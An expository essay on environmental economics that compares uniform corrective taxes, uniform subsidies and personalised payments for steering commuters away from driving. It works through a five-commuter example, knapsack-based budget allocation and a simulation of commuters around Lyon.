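# Personalised payments and uniform taxes when the planner does not know individual preferences

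## The planner's problem and the two policies

An external harm is a cost, measured in money, that one person's choice imposes on other people. Someone who drives to work pays for fuel and parking, but other people breathe the exhaust, sit longer in traffic and run a higher risk of an accident. Because drivers do not pay for these harms, more people drive than would if they did. A planner is a government or other body that sets taxes or payments to influence such choices. To reduce harmful choices, the planner can charge everyone for the harm at the same rate, or offer individuals different sums of money to choose something else.

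Under both policies, the planner can find out who drives and estimate how much their driving harms everyone else, but it cannot observe how much each driver would lose by taking the bus. One driver might spend an extra ten minutes reading, while another might have to change buses twice and walk a long way in the dark after a late shift.

### What the planner sees

A field experiment in Swiss cities gives an idea of how much a planner can measure. In 2019 and 2020, about 3,700 people let a smartphone app track their travel for eight weeks, according to the University of Basel's *Transport pricing in practice*. The app logged how far they went and by what means, and the researchers used this to calculate the external cost of each trip. *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice* (Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues, 2026) counts climate damage, the health effects of pollution and of physical activity,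 accidents and congestion. The researchers gave participants a budget and deducted a charge from it that varied by time, place and means of transport. The working-paper version reports that external costs fell by 4.6%, mainly because people drove less and travelled by other means.

So a planner can measure choices and harms, at least roughly and with people's consent. Preferences are much harder to measure. Tracking apps don't record how much a participant dislikes the bus. At most, when a person keeps driving under a charge, the planner learns that they would rather pay it than switch.

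Javaudin, Araldo and de Palma (2023), in *Personalized Incentives with Constrained Regulator's Budget*, write the problem down in a form that covers taxes and payments alike. Each person chooses from a list of alternatives, and the list may differ from person to person, since not everyone owns a car or lives near a bus stop. Each alternative has a private value V, which is what it is worth to that person in euros once fares, time and discomfort have been taken off. The planner can attach a sum of money z to any alternative, positive for a payment and negative for a tax. The person's utility from an alternative is then

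U = V + z

and the person takes the alternative with the highest U. The default choice is the one the person makes when every z is zero. Suppose a commuter values the trip by car at €12 and the trip by bus at €9. Driving is her default choice, and her switching cost is the difference, €3. Javaudin and colleagues prove that this difference is also the smallest payment that will move her to the bus. Strictly, €3 leaves her indifferent, so they assume that people settle ties in favour of the less harmful alternative. A planner who distrusts that assumption can add a cent.

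The formula makes a strong assumption, called quasi-linear utility, that one more euro adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever she chooses or owns. Three euros are worth as much to the commuter on the bus as in the car, and as much in a good year as in a bad one. This lets a single number represent her switching cost. The assumption is standard in applied work, but it is least plausible for people with little money. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) also adopt it in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, although they point to low-income rural households in France that already spend up to 30% of their income on transport. A daily charge of €4 surely burdens such a household more than a rich one. Adding up euros across different people also assumes that a euro to one person counts the same as a euro to another.

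### Five commuters

In this example, five people, A to E, all drive to work, and each person's driving causes €4 of external harm a day. *The Social Cost of Automobility, Cycling and Walking in the European Union* (Gössling, Choi and colleagues, 2019) puts the external cost of driving at €0.11 per kilometre, so €4 corresponds to a fairly long round-trip commute of about 36 kilometres. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the bus causes no harm. The five people differ only in their switching costs.

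| Commuter | Switching cost (€ a day) | Harm avoided by switching (€ a day) | Net gain from switching (€ a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| D | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| E | 10 | 4 | −6 |

A, B and C should take the bus, while D and E should keep driving. If A, B and C switch, they spare other people €12 of harm at a cost to themselves of €6, a net gain of €6 a day. If D switched, D would lose €6 to save everyone else €4, and E would lose even more for the same saving. Sending all five to the bus would avoid €20 of harm at a private cost of €22, so it would be worse than leaving them all in their cars.

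The mean switching cost is €4.40, slightly above the harm of a drive. A planner who knew only that figure might conclude that nobody should switch, and so forgo the whole €6 gain. The gain comes from differences in people's switching costs, which the planner does not see.

The example also assumes that one person's choice does not change the others' figures. Javaudin and colleagues make the same assumption about private values and harms. It fails on a crowded road, because D and E get to work faster once A, B and C are no longer in traffic. Javaudin and colleagues defend the assumption for their simulated policy by noting that fewer than 1.6% of commuters changed their means of transport.

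### Where the two policies come from

The idea of a corrective tax goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, he collected cases of what he called "uncharged disservices", such as a landowner's rabbits overrunning a neighbour's fields, a factory spoiling a residential quarter, and motor cars wearing out the roads. Buyer and seller cannot remove such a harm by changing their contract, because the harm falls on somebody else. The state can step in, and Pigou thought the most obvious means were "bounties and taxes". He found an incomplete example in the British petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, whose proceeds went to the upkeep of the roads.

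A uniform tax, as the term is used here, charges everyone the same rate per unit of harm. In the textbook version, the tax equals the harm, so each of the five commuters would pay €4 for a drive. A tax on carbon dioxide alone works the same way. Javaudin and colleagues use a price of €100 per tonne and emissions of 0.193 kilograms per kilometre, which comes to about 70 cents for a 36-kilometre drive, for any driver. The planner does not need to know individual switching costs to levy such a tax, because each driver compares the charge with his or her own cost.

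A uniform subsidy, a modern counterpart to Pigou's bounty, pays one rate per unit of harm avoided. For example, Tripod, a scheme that Araldo and other colleagues proposed in 2019, rewards travellers in proportion to the energy they save. Under a uniform subsidy of €4 per avoided drive, A, B and C would each receive €4 for taking the bus.

With personalised payments, the planner sets a separate sum for each person, ideally equal to that person's switching cost, so that A receives €1, B €2 and C €3. Javaudin and colleagues illustrate the saving with two car buyers, one who will accept a low-emission model for a discount of €2,000 and another who will accept it for €5,000. Paying each buyer the required sum costs €7,000. A flat subsidy has to be €5,000 per buyer to persuade both, so it costs €10,000 and gives the first buyer €3,000 more than necessary. That €3,000 is an overpayment, the part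 of a payment that exceeds the recipient's switching cost. Economists call an overpayment an information rent when the recipient gets it because the planner cannot observe the recipient's switching cost.

Proposals of this kind are recent. Javaudin, Araldo and de Palma first presented theirs in a conference paper, *Large-Scale Allocation of Personalized Incentives* (2022). In the same year, *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (2022) applied individual payments to traffic jams, after a decade of trials that rewarded drivers for avoiding the rush hour. Resentment of taxes and the growth of personal data prompted the turn towards individual treatment. Many people regard taxes as unfair because they don't account for the alternatives each person has. Governments also hold far more information on individuals than they used to, and Javaudin and colleagues mention satellite positioning,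 social networks and connected devices as sources from which a planner might estimate preferences. They acknowledge that privacy and the law matter but leave both aside. In most of their analysis they also assume that the planner knows every private value exactly, whereas Araldo and colleagues let the planner infer a person's preferences from past choices.

### Three meanings of "better"

People who disagree about which policy is better often have different standards in mind. One standard is that the right people switch, meaning those whose switching costs are below the harm they would avoid. Another is that the policy spares the public budget, and a third is that nobody ends up worse off than before. The example of the five commuters shows how differently the policies can fare under these standards. The table also includes an order to A, B and C to leave their cars at home, and assumes for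 now that the planner knows enough to carry out each policy.

| Policy | Who takes the bus | Public budget (€ a day) | Five commuters together (€ a day) | Commuters who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tax of €4 per drive | A, B, C | +8 | −14 | all five |
| Uniform subsidy of €4 per avoided drive | A, B, C | −12 | +6 | none |
| Personalised payments of €1, €2 and €3 | A, B, C | −6 | 0 | none |
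| Order to A, B and C | A, B, C | 0 | −6 | A, B, C |

The four policies tie by the first standard. In every row, the budget and the commuters together lose €6 and other people are spared €12 of harm, so society gains €6. Money that passes between the planner and a commuter cancels out, so only the commuters' choices affect the total. Economists call such a gain a Kaldor–Hicks improvement because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so.

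Javaudin and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale when they simulated the journeys to work of about 222,000 people in the Rhône department, around Lyon. They designed four policies to produce the same choices and the same cut of 17.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. Personalised payments cost the planner €1,799 a day and left every commuter's utility unchanged. Orders cost the planner nothing and the commuters €1,799. A uniform subsidy on the Tripod model cost €3,597, half of it overpayment. The tax raised about €116,000 and cost commuters about €118,000, because some 86% of them paid it, while only 1.6% changed how they travelled. (Javaudin and colleagues report the commuters' loss as €114,369, but this is a sign error, since by their own definitions the loss must exceed the revenue by €1,799.) Someone who cares only about emissions has no reason to prefer any of these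 policies, but a finance minister and a commuter would prefer different ones.

A policy's effect on the budget also changes its total gain. Ordinary taxes discourage work and trade, so raising a euro usually costs society more than a euro. This extra loss is the cost of public funds. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, cite an early estimate by the economist William Vickrey, who studied the New York subway deficit in the 1950s. He put the full cost of covering it from city taxes at 130 cents per dollar, an extra loss of 30 cents. At that rate, the €6 of personalised payments to A, B and C carry a further cost of €1.80, which reduces the net gain from €6 to €4.20. The €12 subsidy leaves a gain of only €2.40. The tax's €8 of revenue can replace €8 of ordinary taxes, which raises its gain to €8.40. Once the cost of public funds is counted, the four policies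 no longer produce the same total gain.

The weight this deserves is uncertain. Johansson and Kriström note that the full cost of raising a euro is sometimes below one euro, which would make the extra loss negative. In *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds: A Brief Guide*, Bastani (2023) finds no scholarly consensus on how to define this cost or how large it is.

Araldo and colleagues build a concern for the budget into the planner's aim in another way. Their planner minimises the external harm plus β times the payments, leaving out the travellers' own losses. If β is 1 and each payment exactly equals the traveller's switching cost, this omission makes no difference, because the €6 that the planner pays A, B and C is also the €6 that they lose. If the planner overpays, the difference can be large. The uniform subsidy of €4 costs €12 and avoids €12 of harm, so it produces no net gain under this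 objective, although society is €6 better off before any cost of public funds.

The third and most demanding standard is a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. Personalised payments meet this standard for the commuters, but not necessarily for the taxpayers who fund the €6. Commuter A gives up €1 of comfort and receives €1, so A is as well off as before, while other people enjoy cleaner air. People who live along the road gain more than they pay if they bear most of the €12 of harm, but a taxpayer in a distant village who never breathed the exhaust pays a share and gets nothing back. Javaudin and colleagues consider the policy fair because they see it as a Pareto improvement, though whether equal treatment allows different payments for the same bus ride is a separate dispute.

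## Why a uniform tax needs little information

Under a tax of €4 per drive, A, B and C take the bus although the planner knows nobody's switching cost. C, for example, prefers the car to the bus by €3, so the tax puts the bus €1 ahead. In general, a person who faces a charge of t for driving keeps driving only if

switching cost > t

The planner wants people to keep driving only if their switching cost exceeds the harm. If t equals the harm, each commuter who compares t with their own switching cost makes the choice that the planner would have made for them with full knowledge. D and E keep driving and pay the tax, and this burden raises separate questions of fairness.

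The planner can infer only that three people have switching costs of at most €4 and that two have higher ones, so it does not learn that A would have switched for €1. Javaudin and colleagues accept that a single subsidy rate, such as Tripod's, makes sense when the planner has no information on individual preferences.

To choose which commuters to order to leave their cars at home, a planner needs to know their individual switching costs, which a uniform tax does not require. A planner who wants three cars off the road but cannot tell the commuters apart might pick three people at random. Across the ten possible groups of three, total switching costs average €13.20, more than the €12 of harm avoided. Only four of the groups produce a net gain, and the cheapest, A, B and C, costs €6.

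### Why one rate is cheapest

Suppose the planner charges C €2 per drive and D €7. C now drives and D takes the bus. If they swap places but each keeps the old tax bill, C loses €3 by taking the bus and D gains €6 by driving again. If D then pays C €4.50, both are €1.50 better off, while the number of cars on the road and the tax revenue stay the same. Charging different rates had therefore wasted €3 in total.

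Under a single tax rate t, no such bargain exists, because everyone on the bus has a switching cost of at most t and everyone in a car has a higher one. Sending a bus passenger back to the car therefore saves at most t, while getting a driver to take the empty seat costs more than t.

The argument extends to whole groups, and to people whose drives cause different amounts of harm, provided that the tax is proportional to the harm. Let s be a person's switching cost, h the harm that the person would avoid by switching, and r the tax per unit of harm. The person switches if s − rh is zero or less. Now add up s − rh over everyone who switches. No other group can have a lower total, because this one contains everybody who lowers the sum and nobody who raises it. Write K for the group's total switching cost and H for the harm it avoids, and K′ and H′ for the same totals in any other group. Then

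K − rH ≤ K′ − rH′, and so K′ ≥ K + r(H′ − H)

If the other group avoids at least as much harm, the last term is zero or positive, so that group's switching cost K′ is at least K. The tax therefore achieves its reduction in harm at the lowest possible cost. The proof does not show that some tax rate will meet every target exactly. Each commuter avoids either €4 of harm or none, so a planner who wants to avoid €10 of harm has to accept €8 or €12 instead.

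"Cheapest" here refers to switching costs alone, not to the tax that D and E pay.

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, proved the result for factories, which can cut their emissions little by little. A factory that pays a tax on emissions will keep cutting them until removing one more unit would cost as much as the tax. Since all factories pay the same rate, the last unit removed costs the same everywhere, and moving part of the reduction from one factory to another saves nothing. A rule that every factory must halve its emissions wastes money that a tax would have saved if the next unit costs one factory ten times as much to remove as another.

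The formal proof is based on minimising the total cost of producing given outputs, subject to a limit on total waste. The solution gives the limit a "shadow price", the amount by which total cost would fall if the limit were one unit looser. If each unit of waste is taxed at that price, firms that minimise their own costs also meet the conditions for minimising total cost. Firms only have to produce their chosen output as cheaply as they can and take the tax rate as given. They need not maximise profits or face strong competition.

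Allen Kneese and Blair Bower had already suggested uniform pollution taxes in 1968, according to the history *Efficiency without Optimality*. Baumol and Oates cite a calculation by Kneese and Bower in which uniform charges reached a given level of water quality at about half the cost of direct controls. This is only one case, but it gives some idea of how much a planner can lose by ignoring differences in cost.

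### What the planner must know

The information that a tax requires depends on what the planner wants from it.

| Aim | What the planner must know in advance | What it must observe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the harm | The harm per drive | Who drives |
| Reach a target at the first attempt | How many people have switching costs below each possible rate | Who drives |
| Reach a target by trial | Nothing about switching costs | Who drives, and the total after each change of rate |

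The planner does not need to know who has which switching cost in any of these cases. To take three cars off the road at the first attempt, it needs only an anonymous list of the five costs, which lets it work out that any rate from €3 to just under €6 will work.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) shows that a planner who is uncertain about the harm should set the tax equal to the expected harm. Say a drive is equally likely to cause €1 or €7 of harm, so the tax is €4. If the harm turns out to be €7, D should have taken the bus too, and if it turns out to be €1, B and C should have kept driving. But a planner who knew all five switching costs, and no more about the harm, would also have compared each cost with €4, and so could not have done better than the tax. This holds if the uncertainty about harm is unrelated to switching costs.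 Kaplow and Shavell think this assumption is usually reasonable, since the effect of a pollutant on the human body has little to do with the technology for reducing it.

Baumol and Oates thought that even the harm was too hard to estimate, because pollution affects huge numbers of people and damage to health or to a view has no obvious price. A subtler problem arises when the harm per unit depends on the total. In their example, a factory causes 50 cents of smoke damage per unit of output today, but would cause only 20 cents once everyone had made the best adjustments. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut output too far. So the planner has to know what the harm would be after adjustments that haven't happened yet, and the best adjustments depend on what reductions cost. This problem doesn't arise if each drive causes €4 of harm however many people drive.

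Their alternative was to give up on the ideal tax and choose a standard, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air. The planner sets a rate, measures the result, and raises the rate if the air is still too dirty. With the five commuters and a target of three fewer cars, the planner can find the rate without asking anyone about the bus. It might start at €1.50 and see one person switch, raise the rate to €2.50 and see two, and stop at €3.50, when three have switched.

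Trial and error is costly. Firms have to alter their plants as the rate changes, and Baumol and Oates recommend warning them in advance so that they can build in flexibility, which also costs money. A commuter might sell the car at €7 and want it back at €4. The target can also be a bad one. If the planner insists on four fewer cars, the tax will achieve this at the lowest cost, but D's switch will cost D more than it spares others. Baumol and Oates admit that their standards are somewhat arbitrary, and would use them only where the harm is plainly large and feasible reductions are cheap by comparison. They also suggest tightening a standard that proves unexpectedly cheap to meet.

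### When the planner misjudges demand

Suppose the bus company cuts its service and everyone's switching cost rises by €3.50, to €4.50, €5.50, €6.50, €9.50 and €13.50. The planner doesn't know this and still expects three people to switch. Under the €4 tax nobody switches, which is the right outcome because even A would lose more than the €4 of harm avoided. The planner collects €20 instead of the €8 it expected, but its wrong forecast doesn't distort anyone's choice. A firm limit of two cars would have forced three people onto the bus at a cost of at least €16.50 to avoid €12 of harm.

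The comparison has a different result if the harm has a threshold, for example if two cars do no harm but each further car costs other people €20. Before the cut in service, a €4 tax and a limit of two cars both take A, B and C off the road. After the cut, all five people drive under the tax and cause €60 of harm, while the limit prevents all of that harm at a cost of €16.50.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out when a planner does better by setting a price and when by setting a quantity. The planner must fix a single price or a single quantity before learning what reductions cost, and cannot change it for a while. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of reduction, and marginal benefit is that unit's value to society. Weitzman treats both as straight lines near the planned amount. As reductions grow, marginal cost rises at rate c and marginal benefit falls at rate b.

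Suppose marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by an amount a. Under a fixed quantity nothing changes. Under a fixed price, people reduce by a/c less than planned. They thereby avoid reductions that would have cost a²/2c more than the price, but society forgoes benefits worth ba²/2c² more than the price. If σ² is the average value of a², the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

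Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Setting a price is better than setting a quantity if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse if it is flatter. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, illustrates this rule with two extreme cases. If every unit does the same harm, the slope of marginal benefit, b, is zero and a single tax is exactly right. If harm jumps at a threshold, the planner should fix the quantity at that threshold. The size of the planner's error, σ², affects only how much better one instrument is than the other.

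With many people, it also matters whether the planner's errors are independent or shared. When the planner controls each producer separately and costs vary independently, Weitzman finds that the advantage of a price over a quota increases with the number of producers. Under a price, high-cost producers do less and low-cost producers do more, while errors in the total tend to cancel out. Among a city's commuters, differences such as who has a sick child this week tend to average out in the same way. A cut in bus services affects everyone at once, so the resulting error in the planner's estimate of demand does not average out, and the original formula still applies.

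Weitzman also argued that prices do not save information, because in principle finding the right price takes exactly the same knowledge as finding the right quantity. This is true in his general case, where the planner must know both marginal benefit and marginal cost to find the price at which they are equal. It is not true when the harm per unit is constant, because the right price then equals that harm, while the right quantity still depends on everyone's costs.

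Kaplow and Shavell object that Weitzman's result requires a single rate that the planner cannot revise, even though the harm per unit varies. The planner could instead publish a schedule in which the charge for each additional unit equals the harm of that unit. This requires knowing only the harm schedule, whereas setting the best single rate or the best single quantity also requires knowing the likely costs. A quantity limit is a crude schedule, with a charge of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive one beyond it, so it cannot do better than the best schedule.

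Weitzman had rejected schedules as costly to draw up and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell answer that people cope with income tax tables. This seems right for a single polluter, but with many polluters the proper rate depends on what everyone else does, which nobody knows when deciding how much to pollute. Kaplow and Shavell conjecture that people would learn to predict the rate, or that the planner would revise it each period based on the previous period's total. Baumol and Oates had warned that repeatedly adjusting a tax to match measured harm may not bring it to the right level, even in theory.

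Kaplow and Shavell describe one scheme in which the planner needs no information about switching costs. The planner issues tradable permits and charges a fee for using each one, based on the harm that the corresponding unit causes. In the threshold example, two driving permits carry no fee and the rest carry a fee of €20. D and E buy the free ones from whoever holds them, nobody finds it worth €20 to drive, and two cars remain on the road both before and after the cut in bus services.

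Kaplow and Shavell therefore have the stronger argument, but Weitzman's rule remains useful for a planner who can change its tax rate only slowly. How much this delay matters depends on the harm. One year's carbon dioxide emissions barely change the stock in the atmosphere, so Kaplow regards a fixed rate as nearly ideal for a few years at a time, with later rates taken from a schedule announced in advance. A planner who misjudges how many people will give up driving loses little by taxing their carbon at a fixed rate, but could lose a great deal by using a fixed rate to keep a road just below gridlock.

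### What the result assumes

The least-cost proof allows one person's drive to do more harm than another's, but each unit of the thing taxed must do the same harm, and the planner must be able to measure it. A flat charge per drive doesn't meet this condition if some cars are much dirtier than others. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies a planner who knows only the average harm per unit and judges each policy by its worst possible outcome. For this planner, a uniform tax equal to the average harm per unit is best if heavier users tend to do less harm per unit, and it requires no knowledge of demand. If heavier users tend to do more harm per unit, or if the planner cannot tell, a ceiling on each person's use is best.

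The proof also assumes that a euro is worth the same to everyone. If a euro is worth more to A than to D, A may give up the car because A is poor, not because the bus suits A better.

Finally, summing s − rh across people is valid only if one person's switch does not change another person's costs or harm. This condition is plausible for a modest carbon charge, but much less so for a toll meant to reduce congestion.

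## Personalised payments when preferences are known

The planner has to know each person's switching cost to set personalised payments, but not to set a uniform tax. Javaudin and colleagues mostly assume that the planner has this knowledge. No real planner does, but the assumption lets them calculate the most that personalised payments could achieve, and therefore how much the missing knowledge would be worth.

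With an unlimited budget, the planner would pay everyone whose switching cost is below the harm their switch would prevent, and no one else. Javaudin and colleagues study a planner with a fixed budget, who must decide which people to pay and, when a person has several less harmful alternatives, which one to pay for.

### The budget as a knapsack

For each person i and alternative j, let s be the switching cost and h the harm avoided, both measured from that person's default choice. For the default choice itself, both are zero. The planner sets x to 1 if it wants person i to choose alternative j, and to 0 otherwise. Its problem is then

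maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Q

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every person i

xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1

The planner maximises the total harm avoided. The first constraint keeps the payments within the budget Q, and the second gives each person exactly one alternative, which may be the default. One offer per person is enough, since paying for an alternative the planner does not want the person to choose cannot help.

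This is the multiple-choice knapsack problem from operations research. In the plain knapsack problem, a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that the bag can carry. In the multiple-choice version, the items are divided into classes, and the hiker takes one from each. Here each person is a class, each alternative is an item, and the budget is the capacity of the bag. A firm faces the same problem when it wants to spend a fixed sum on discounts to steer customers towards its more profitable products.

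The number of possible selections grows rapidly with the population. Twenty people with five ways of getting to work allow about 95 trillion combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best selection in every case without computing time growing explosively as the population grows. Javaudin and colleagues therefore adapt a standard approximation method that runs quickly and has a guaranteed limit on how far its result can fall short of the best one.

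### Removing options that waste money

Suppose the planner has €5 a day to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and three people to choose from. Person 1 can drive to a station and take the train from there, or take the bus all the way. The other two each have only one alternative to the car.

| Person | Alternative | Switching cost (€) | CO2 saved (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car and train | 2 | 4 |
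| 1 | Bus all the way | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | Bus | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Bus | 4 | 5 |

Before choosing, the planner can drop any dominated options. An option is dominated if another saves at least as much and costs less. If person 1 could also share a car with a colleague, at a switching cost of €3 and a saving of 3 kg, the planner would never pay for it, because the train saves more and costs less. Similarly, if carbon dioxide is the only harm, walking and cycling both emit nothing, so the planner can drop whichever the person likes less.

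Other options are poor value even though no single alternative beats them. Suppose person 1 had an option that saved 4.5 kg at a switching cost of €4. Moving her from the train to this option would save another 0.5 kg for €2, and moving her from it to the bus would save a further 1.5 kg for €1. A planner willing to pay for the first move should also pay for the second. Javaudin and colleagues call such an option LP-dominated, after linear programming, and remove it as well.

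Removing an LP-dominated option can lead to a worse choice, whereas removing a dominated option never does. If person 1 were the only person and the planner had exactly €4, the best option would be the one that saves 4.5 kg. That option is not on the shortened list, so the planner would have to choose the train, which saves 4 kg. The planner accepts this occasional loss because the remaining options have a simple structure. When each person's remaining options are ordered by payment, each move to the next option saves less per extra euro than the move before.

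### The greedy rule and its error

The relevant measure is incremental efficiency, the extra harm avoided per extra euro when a person moves up one step. Person 2's bus ride saves 3 kg per euro, person 1's train ride 2 kg, and person 3's bus ride 1.25 kg. Moving person 1 from the train to the bus would save another 2 kg for another €3, about 0.67 kg per euro.

The greedy rule ranks all these steps from the most to the least efficient, pays for them in that order and stops at the first one the budget cannot cover. It pays person 2 first and then person 1 to take the train, which saves 7 kg for €3 in total. Person 3 would need €4 and only €2 is left, so the rule stops. The best selection is to pay persons 2 and 3 and leave person 1 in the car, which saves 8 kg for exactly €5.

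Javaudin and colleagues prove a limit on this error. If e is the incremental efficiency of the step at which the rule stopped, then

best possible saving − greedy saving ≤ e × unspent budget

In the example, the limit is 1.25 × 2 = 2.5 kg, and the actual gap is 1 kg. If people could switch partially, the planner would spend its last €2 on moving person 3 halfway, for 2.5 kg. This would be the best use of the money, because every more efficient step has already been taken. Requiring each person to switch fully or not at all cannot improve the result.

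The inequality behind the uniform tax leads to the same limit. Let r = 1/e, which is €0.80 per kilogram here. Each person's place in the greedy selection has the lowest possible s − rh, so K − rH ≤ K′ − rH′ for any other selection. The other selection can therefore save at most (K′ − K)/r more than the greedy selection. Since K′ cannot exceed the budget, K′ − K is at most €2, and the extra saving is at most 2/0.80 = 2.5 kg.

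The error depends on how much money is left over.

| Budget (€) | Greedy rule saves (kg) | Best possible (kg) | Limit on the gap (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Whenever the rule spends its whole budget, its selection is the best one for that sum. A planner can therefore stop the calculation early and still have the best policy for the money allocated so far, or resume it if the budget grows. A single run also traces a curve showing how much harm the planner can avoid with each budget up to the maximum, and this curve flattens as the cheap steps run out.

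In a large population the error almost disappears, because one person's payment is tiny compared with the budget.

### A tax that produces the same choices

The greedy rule also gives a uniform tax with the same effect. Someone who pays a tax of r euros per kilogram will take a further step if the tax saved is at least the extra switching cost, that is, if the step avoids at least 1/r kilograms per euro of that cost. The greedy rule accepts steps down to a certain efficiency and rejects the rest, so a tax whose cut-off, 1/r, lies between the efficiencies of the last accepted step and the first rejected one leads everyone to the same choices.

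The last accepted step in the example saves 2 kg per euro and the first rejected one saves 1.25 kg, so any tax from €0.50 to just under €0.80 per kilogram will work. At €0.75, person 1 avoids €3 of tax by taking the train at a cost of €2. Taking the bus instead would save her another €1.50 of tax but cost another €3, so she stays on the train. Person 2 avoids €2.25 at a cost of €1 and switches, while person 3 would avoid €3.75 at a cost of €4 and keeps driving.

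Javaudin and colleagues set the rate at exactly 1/e, or €0.80. At that rate person 3 is indifferent, and under their rule for ties would take the less harmful alternative. Person 3 would then switch too, bringing total switching costs to €7, above the €5 limit in their theorem. A rate slightly below €0.80 solves the problem, and among thousands of commuters one extra switch would make little difference.

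A planner who knows everyone's preferences can skip a cheap step when another selection fits the budget better, which a uniform tax cannot do. In the best selection for €5, person 3 switches and person 1 does not, but any tax high enough to move person 3 also moves person 1, whose first step costs less per kilogram. Skipping that step gains 1 kg here. In the simulation of commuters around Lyon, the gain could be at most about 7 kg out of almost 18 tonnes. In terms of the choices people make, knowing everyone's preferences therefore gives the planner almost no advantage over a well-chosen tax.

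### Who pays

The difference between the policies is in the money, and a short piece of accounting shows how. Let V₀ be the private value of a person's default choice, V the private value of what the person chooses under the policy, and z the sum the planner gives the person, negative if it is a tax. The planner spends z. Compared with having no policy, the person loses V₀ − (V + z). Adding the two gives

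z + V₀ − V − z = V₀ − V

The payment cancels, and what remains is the person's switching cost. Summed over everyone,

public spending + people's losses = total switching cost

The total switching cost is never negative, because nobody has an alternative with a higher private value than their default choice. The planner and the public therefore cannot both gain, leaving aside the harm avoided. Two policies that lead to the same choices have the same total switching cost and differ only in who bears it.

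For the five commuters the total is €6, and with personalised payments the planner pays all of it. The €12 cost of a uniform €4 subsidy includes another €6 of overpayment, €3 for A, €2 for B and €1 for C. The planner can trim this by cutting the subsidy to €3, which is just enough to move C, but that still costs €9. It cannot go lower without losing C. In general, a subsidy of r per unit of harm avoided overpays each person who switches by rh − s. (Javaudin and colleagues print a formula for this gap in which the rate is upside down and the sign of the switching cost is reversed, but the first line of their proof is correct.)

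One of their main theorems is that the best personalised payments for a budget Q avoid at least as much harm as any other policy, including taxes and orders, whose total switching cost is at most Q. They prove this by noting that if another policy did better, the planner could produce the same choices with personalised payments costing no more than Q. But any policy that leads to the same choices as the best payments is equally optimal, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer payments to a tax.

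A tax and a uniform subsidy can be written as one policy. The planner gives each person a free allowance of harm, charges r for every unit above it and pays r for every unit below it. The allowance does not depend on what the person chooses, so it changes nobody's choice. The policy is an ordinary tax if the allowance is zero and a uniform subsidy if the allowance equals the harm of the default choice. For the five commuters at €4 a drive, moving from the tax to the subsidy means giving away allowances for five drives, worth €20, which is the difference between collecting €8 and spending €12.

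A planner who knew everyone's switching cost could also reproduce the personalised payments this way, by giving A an allowance of a quarter of a drive, B half a drive, C three quarters, and D and E a whole drive each. A, B and C would take the bus and receive €1, €2 and €3 respectively, while D and E would drive and pay nothing. The price of harm is €4 for everyone, and only the transfer differs from person to person. As before, this treats a euro as worth the same to everyone.

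### Commuters around Lyon

The Rhône simulation quantifies these differences. Javaudin and colleagues used French census data from 2015 to 2019 on people who live and work in the department, with one person per household. They excluded people who worked from home and about 2,000 with very long journeys, which left 221,571 commuters. Each could choose among up to five means of transport: car, public transport, walking, cycling and motorcycle. The census gives only the town or city district of home and work, so the researchers computed travel times between town halls, assuming no road congestion.

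A census does not record private values, so the researchers estimated them with a multinomial logit model, which predicts the probability of each choice. The predictors were travel time, age, sex, occupation and the number of cars in the household. Two people with the same characteristics often travel differently, so the researchers also added a random number to each person's value for each alternative. They then converted the values into euros, using an estimate that French car commuters value an hour of travel time at €9.17. In the full-information version, the planner knows the random numbers too. The "known" preferences are therefore simulated, and the study tests the policy but not whether a planner could find out what commuters want.

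The researchers counted only carbon dioxide as harm. They assigned every car the same emissions per kilometre and divided the emissions of public transport among its passengers. On these assumptions, the commuters emit 595 tonnes a day.

With a budget of €1,800 a day, the greedy rule took about six seconds to run on an ordinary computer. Under it, 3,486 people received an average of 52 cents each, and €1.41 was left unspent. The payments cut emissions by 17.9 tonnes a day, or 3% of the commuters' total. About three quarters of the recipients moved from the car to public transport, and the share of commuters who drove fell from 57.3% to 55.8%. The average recipient emitted about 5 kg less a day, roughly what a car emits over 27 kilometres.

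The payments are so small because they go to people who only just prefer the car and whose journeys cause a lot of emissions. In a logit model some people are always close to indifference, because the random numbers spread everyone's values smoothly. Real commuters may be more set in their habits, in which case 52 cents would persuade fewer of them to switch. The simulation also lets everyone choose a car, bicycle or motorcycle, whether or not they own one, which Javaudin and colleagues call a strong assumption.

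In their comparison, they set the orders, the carbon tax and the uniform subsidy to produce the same choices as these payments. The subsidy follows Tripod's rule.

Tripod rewards travellers in tokens, and the number of tokens equals the energy saved divided by a rate called the Token Energy Efficiency. Everyone who travels in the same time slot faces the same rate. The system sets the rate by simulating several values under predicted congestion and keeping the one that works best. It then hands out tokens on a first-come, first-served basis until the budget runs out. Tripod therefore needs a good forecast of how travellers as a whole will respond, but doesn't need to know any individual's switching cost. In the comparison, Tripod had nearly the best possible rate and full knowledge of the day's travellers, but could not vary the rate over the day.

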